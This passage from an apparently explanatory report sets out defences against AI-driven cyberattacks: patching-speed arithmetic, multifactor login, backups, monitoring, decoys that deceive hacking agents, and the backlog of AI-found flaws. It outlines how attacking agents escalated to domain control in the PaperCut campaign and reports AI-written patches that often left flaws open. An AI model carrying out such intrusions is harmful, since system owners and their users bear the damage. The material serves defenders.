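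Some owners of industrial control systems exposed to the internet are hard to warn. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts roughly 134,000 such systems, about 70% of them on consumer and mobile networks. Public records for addresses on these networks often name only the telecoms company, so a researcher who finds an exposed pump controller may have no way to reach its operator. Governments could arrange for telecoms companies to pass warnings on.

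### Faster patching

Faster patching directly counters attackers who turn published fixes into exploits. Let *h* be the number of days it takes for half of the unpatched machines to get an update, and let *d* be the day after the fix when an exploit appears. If owners keep updating at the same rate, the share of machines still unpatched on day *t* is 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>. Adding up this share from day *d* onwards gives the average time a machine is exposed to a working exploit:

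exposure = (*h* / 0.693) × 2<sup>−*d*/*h*</sup>

The table compares an exploit that appears after a month with one that appears after a day. Its last two rows use upgrade rates that Censys measured between January 2024 and May 2026. Each month, owners upgraded 5% to 9% of exposed servers running Jenkins, a program for building software. The usual rate for Cleo, a file-transfer program, was 1.9%.

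| Time for half of unpatched machines to update | Exposure if the exploit appears on day 30 | Exposure if it appears on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.004 days | 3.4 days |
| 30 days | 21.6 days | 42.3 days |
| 224 days (Jenkins, at 9% a month) | 295 days | 322 days |
| 1,100 days (Cleo, at 1.9% a month) | 1,557 days | 1,586 days |

The last two rows are rough, because Censys counted moves to any newer version and the rates may not stay constant for years. They still show that a faster exploit makes little difference to the slowest updaters, since it adds at most 29 days to an exposure that already lasted most of a year or longer. It makes the largest relative difference to careful organisations, which used to finish patching before an exploit existed.

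Those organisations can still protect themselves well by patching faster. If an exploit appears on day 1, cutting the time for half of machines to update from 30 days to three reduces days of exposure by 92%. That measure assumes attacks arrive steadily, but mass exploitation can reach most victims in a day or two. The main PaperCut campaign began five days after the fix. By then, 89% of machines would still be unpatched if half of those remaining update every 30 days, compared with 31% if half update every three days and 3% if half update every day.

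Abandoned machines limit what faster patching can achieve, so someone has to find and disconnect them. In four business products that Censys tracked, the share of servers on the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less in more than two years. If 10% of machines never get an update and half of the others update every three days, machines are exposed to a day-1 exploit for an average of about 39 days over a year. The abandoned machines account for 92% of that exposure.

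System owners can update quickly when they see a reason to. After CISA listed two critical Cleo flaws as exploited and Cl0p claimed attacks, 63% of the Cleo servers still online had moved to a newer version by January 2025. But *Half Of Security Leaders Knowingly Leave Critical Flaws Open* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey in which 54% of 1,300 security leaders admitted leaving serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes, rising to 66% at companies with $1 billion or more in revenue. The survey's sponsor, Chainguard, sells hardened software components, so it benefits if people think patching fails.

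Installing every update immediately is also risky, since NotPetya arrived in a software update. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, acknowledges the conflict between speed and safety for outside code libraries but recommends automatic patching of internet-facing systems where possible. This compromise is reasonable because those systems face attack first.

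A web application firewall can give defenders more time by blocking suspicious requests before they reach the server. GreyNoise saw a Cloudflare firewall stop the PaperCut agents in at least one case. This shows that firewalls can work against agents, but not how often they do. They can also help before a patch exists.

### Strong login protection

Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen or guessed password is not enough to log in. It mainly addresses the continuity model. It would also have blocked much of the FortiGate campaign, which relied on weak passwords. It doesn't stop exploits that bypass the login page, as the PaperCut exploit did.

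Cybersecurity Dive reports that organisations in the Marsh McLennan study were 1.4 times less likely to suffer damage if they used multifactor authentication for all critical and sensitive data, including remote and administrator access. That is a reduction of about 29%. The study found that multifactor authentication worked only when organisations applied it this broadly, which makes sense because an attacker needs just one unprotected login.

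Incident data suggest a larger effect but cannot measure it. Sophos (2026) traced 67% of 661 cases to problems with identity, such as stolen logins, and found multifactor authentication missing where it mattered in 59%. The second figure is evidence that multifactor authentication protects companies only if a smaller share of similar companies lacked it. If that share were 30%, for example, its absence would be a strong warning sign.

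Multifactor authentication also takes staff time. *The Control Cyber Insurers Expect Is The One IT Teams Find Hardest* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 1,132 IT professionals in which 36% named it among the security practices that cause the most friction, twice the share that named the next practice. Its budget should therefore include user support, or managers will grant the exceptions that attackers look for.

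### Limits on movement and damage

Organisations can also limit what an intruder does after getting in by dividing the network into separate parts, removing unnecessary administrator rights and keeping backups that the intruder cannot reach. This addresses both hands-on intrusion at scale and zero-days.

Of the agents' three routes to domain administrator control in the PaperCut takeovers, one depended on Windows flaws from 2021 and another on PaperCut running with far more access than a print server needs. Installing old patches and tightening account settings could have blocked both routes, even if nobody had detected the attack. GreyNoise concluded that hardening still matters against AI.

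Barriers between networks may not stop an attacker for long on their own. GPT-6.2 Astra crossed Zero Energy's three separate networks in a median of 15.4 hours when nobody was defending them. Dividing a network can force an agent to spend hours on work that might otherwise take minutes, but the delay helps only if a person or an automated system responds in that time.

Backups reduce the damage when other defences fail. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) reports that the average ransomware loss at the insurer Coalition fell by 19% in 2025, to $262,000, and that 86% of victims refused to pay. It attributes the fall to better backups. The improvement was not general, however, as the average loss at another insurer, At-Bay, rose by 16% in the same year, to $508,000.

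Backups also don't protect against data theft. In claims to the insurer Coalition, attacks that combined encryption with theft cost an average of $299,000, compared with $205,000 for theft alone. If perfect backups eliminated that difference, victims of the combined attack would save about a third. Backups need separate passwords and storage, because the FortiGate attacker targeted backup systems.

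### Detection and automated response

Detection software runs on each computer and looks for suspicious behaviour, such as a program reading stored passwords. It may just raise an alarm, or it may also block the activity. Some companies pay an outside team to watch the alarms around the clock.

Detection software alone is not enough. According to At-Bay's *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026), 60% of the victims of the ransomware gang Akira had a leading detection product, and the only ones that avoided full encryption also had 24-hour monitoring. This is encouraging, but some monitored companies may still have been fully encrypted. At-Bay (2026) adds that none of its own monitoring customers filed an Akira claim in 2025. At-Bay has a commercial interest in this result, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many monitoring customers the company has and how many claims they would otherwise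 have made.

At-Bay also reports that two-thirds of Akira's attacks came at night or at weekends. A 40-hour working week leaves 76% of all hours uncovered, so the gang isn't necessarily avoiding office hours. A company that watches its alarms only during office hours will miss most attacks even if they come at random times.

A fast response matters more against agents. The PaperCut agents' takeovers took between five and 144 minutes. Under the formula used for the cyber ranges, if defenders take an average of an hour to stop an intruder, a five-minute takeover succeeds 92% of the time and a 144-minute takeover 9% of the time. If software responds in an average of one minute, even the five-minute takeover succeeds less than 1% of the time. The calculation assumes that the defence eventually recognises every attack, but real products miss some.

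Companies can automate their response to attacks without using AI agents. Adam Tyra, who advises At-Bay's customers on security, told Help Net Security that most detection products can already stop malicious activity, but many companies are uncomfortable letting them do it automatically. A false alarm could disconnect a working server. For a small company that cannot afford monitoring, Tyra recommends turning on automatic blocking and watching the alerts closely, which he says gives almost the same protection. Following this advice costs little, and companies can start with laptops, where a mistaken block interrupts only one person's work.

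### Decoys inside the network

Decoys can also protect an organisation, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. If a network has 20 real machines and five convincing decoys, an intruder who tries five different machines at random has a 71% chance of touching at least one decoy. Decoys therefore help mainly against hands-on intrusion, particularly by agents that explore widely.

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested decoys that use a language model to imitate 16 web applications. The model generates a plausible answer to each request, so there is no real system for the attacker to damage. AI hacking agents sent these decoys an average of 78.5 requests, compared with 30.7 for decoys that followed fixed rules. In most configurations, the agents identified well under 40% of the AI decoys as fake. The decoys usually cost less to run than the agents attacking them.

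Wasting one agent's time may not protect other targets, since an attacker with hundreds of agents can continue with the rest. The experiment measured how long agents stayed and what they cost, but not whether decoys reduced the harm to a company. Decoys are most useful as alarms, which help only organisations that respond to them.

### Finding and fixing flaws at source

Software makers can protect every customer at once by fixing a flaw before attackers find it. This is the main defence against large-scale zero-day discovery, but AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them.

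Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports VulnCheck's count from Anthropic's public ledger, which in November listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. Anthropic (2026) gives a similar total for reported flaws, 5,087, but says 629 had been patched. The share fixed is therefore about 4% by the first count and 12% by the second, possibly because fixes take longer to appear in the ledger.

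Either share leaves a long backlog. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives Anthropic's earlier total as 421 patched flaws, so maintainers fixed about 208 in the ten weeks to November 2. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 flaws would take about four years, even if no new reports arrived.

Not all the flaws that AI finds need urgent repair. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a sample as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that only one of the 126 Glasswing flaws published by August was known to have been exploited. But delaying repairs carries a risk, because others can find the same flaws. At least 18 already had a fix before Anthropic reported them.

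Poor reports make the backlog worse. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic's much higher rate of valid findings, 94.2%, covers only findings that outside security firms had reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure also counts duplicates and real flaws that maintainers will not fix. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without such a review. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* notes that HackerOne paused new submissions to a reward programme for open-source flaws as flaws were being found faster than they could be fixed.

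People fix flaws much faster when they have the time or are paid to do it. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that companies used an Anthropic product to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At about the same time, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of 530 serious flaws, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Shostack + Friends, a security blog, quotes Anthropic's explanation that companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Volunteers can also be quick. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web programs, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of receiving the security company's reports.

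AI can write fixes too, but many do not work. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recent flaws that each required changes in several places. The researchers generated 6,480 patches and excluded 400 in which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix. The others had these results:

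| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw cleanly | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but changed how the program behaved | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Correct guidance raised the share of clean fixes to only 31%, and incorrect guidance lowered it to 15%. More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile. For one program, both models often filtered out dangerous characters instead of replacing the unsafe component that processed them, so a differently written attack might still succeed. Releasing such a patch could be worse than waiting, because attackers can study it to find a flaw they can still exploit.

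Each attempt at a fix cost less than $3 on average. If one attempt in four succeeds, a clean fix costs roughly $10 to generate, but someone still has to pick it out from the failures. No single test can prove that a fix is complete, even though a crash is enough to prove that a flaw exists. 1Password says its limits on cost and settings may have held the models back. A practitioner quoted by SANS (2026) reported remarkably good results when skilled people repeatedly tested the patches and had the AI improve them. Funding for open-source security should therefore go to people who can check and release fixes, as well as to finding more flaws.

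Software makers can also reduce the amount of code attackers can reach. One such change protects against every flaw in the code it cuts off, including flaws nobody has found yet. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic had Claude look for unnecessary exposure in 25 projects. In OpenSSH, a program for remote login, anyone could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before logging in, even though the feature was off by default. The next version put about 20% of the program's code out of reach of anyone who hasn't logged in. The risk may not fall by 20%, because some code is much more dangerous than the rest.

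### Basic measures or AI-run defence

Security specialists disagree about what to fund first. The insurer Resilience (2026) advises organisations to fix basic problems before AI makes them worse. It reports no losses from AI-specific attacks in the first half of 2026, while phishing and other deception accounted for 85.3% of losses.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Resilience's examples of AI-specific attacks include manipulating AI models and misusing agents, but if an agent exploits an ordinary flaw, an insurer could easily record the attack as an ordinary intrusion. The reporting period also ended before the PaperCut campaign. A few large cases can dominate the percentages, since ransomware made up 5.8% of Resilience's claims but 73% of its losses. The insurers agree more on the value of basic measures than on how attackers get in. At-Bay, for example, had no ransomware claim in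 2025 that began with an email.

Francis deSouza, who runs Google's security products business, argues that defence at human speed cannot keep up and that AI agents should investigate alarms and write response plans. Zhuo and colleagues go further, arguing that defenders need agents that can attack, because finding flaws does not reveal which ones an attacker would combine or how. They would confine these agents to audited test networks and use the findings to train defensive agents.

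The PaperCut timings support the call for faster defence, but not specifically for AI. Neither deSouza nor Zhuo and colleagues show that organisations with AI-run defence lose less money. Google sells the agents that deSouza recommends, and researchers who study hacking agents could benefit from the funding Zhuo and colleagues call for. Insurers sell security services, so they have an interest too, but they also pay claims when their advice is wrong.

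The two sides' practical advice differs less than their headlines. In DeSouza's own plan, organisations with weak security start by listing their systems, assigning an owner to each and fixing internet-facing flaws. For most organisations, basic measures and automatic blocking should come first, since an AI agent cannot patch a server that nobody knows about. Large organisations with these defences in place have good reason to test AI-run defence now, because the AI Security Institute's results suggest that a hardened network will not stop the best attacking agents indefinitely. If such agents begin to breach well-protected, monitored companies, the balance of spending should shift towards AI-run defence.

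### What each threat model justifies

Measures that help against several threat models deserve funding first, because they remain useful if one prediction proves wrong. Small organisations also need to share costs. SANS describes a new centre through which five monitoring companies will help American water utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people, which make up more than 90% of the country's water systems.

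The best preparation for a simultaneous attack is the ability to work without the affected systems. After a cyberattack in August 2026, North Carolina's ports returned to normal schedules while staff still processed operations by hand. DeSouza similarly recommends a second system, built on different technology, for extremely critical processes.

The table lists spending priorities based on the evidence. The choices in the first four rows have at least some support from field data or documented attacks, while those in the last two rest more on judgement.

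| Threat model | Small organisation | Large organisation | Software maker | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Multifactor login and automatic updates; replace self-run VPN devices | The same measures on every system, with a named owner for each | Secure settings by default and no shared default passwords | Warn owners of exposed and abandoned systems |
| Faster use of patched flaws | Software that its maker hosts and updates | Patch internet-facing systems within days; use web firewalls until then | Complete fixes that install automatically | Fast public warnings about exploited flaws |
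| Zero-day discovery at scale | Keep systems off the open internet | Separate exposed systems from the rest of the network | AI searches, with enough staff to check and fix the results; less reachable code | Pay maintainers of important open-source software |
| Hands-on intrusion at scale | Automatic blocking, isolated backups and shared monitoring | Round-the-clock monitoring, automatic isolation, decoys and trials of AI-run defence | Programs that run without administrator rights | Fund monitoring for small essential services |
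| Wider pool of attackers | Little beyond the measures above | Little beyond the measures above | Remove easy flaws first | Police work, and trials that measure what AI adds to attackers' skill |
| Simultaneous attack on shared systems | Practise working by hand; keep offline backups | Alternatives to critical suppliers and systems | Protect the update system and release updates in stages | Joint exercises and reserve response teams |
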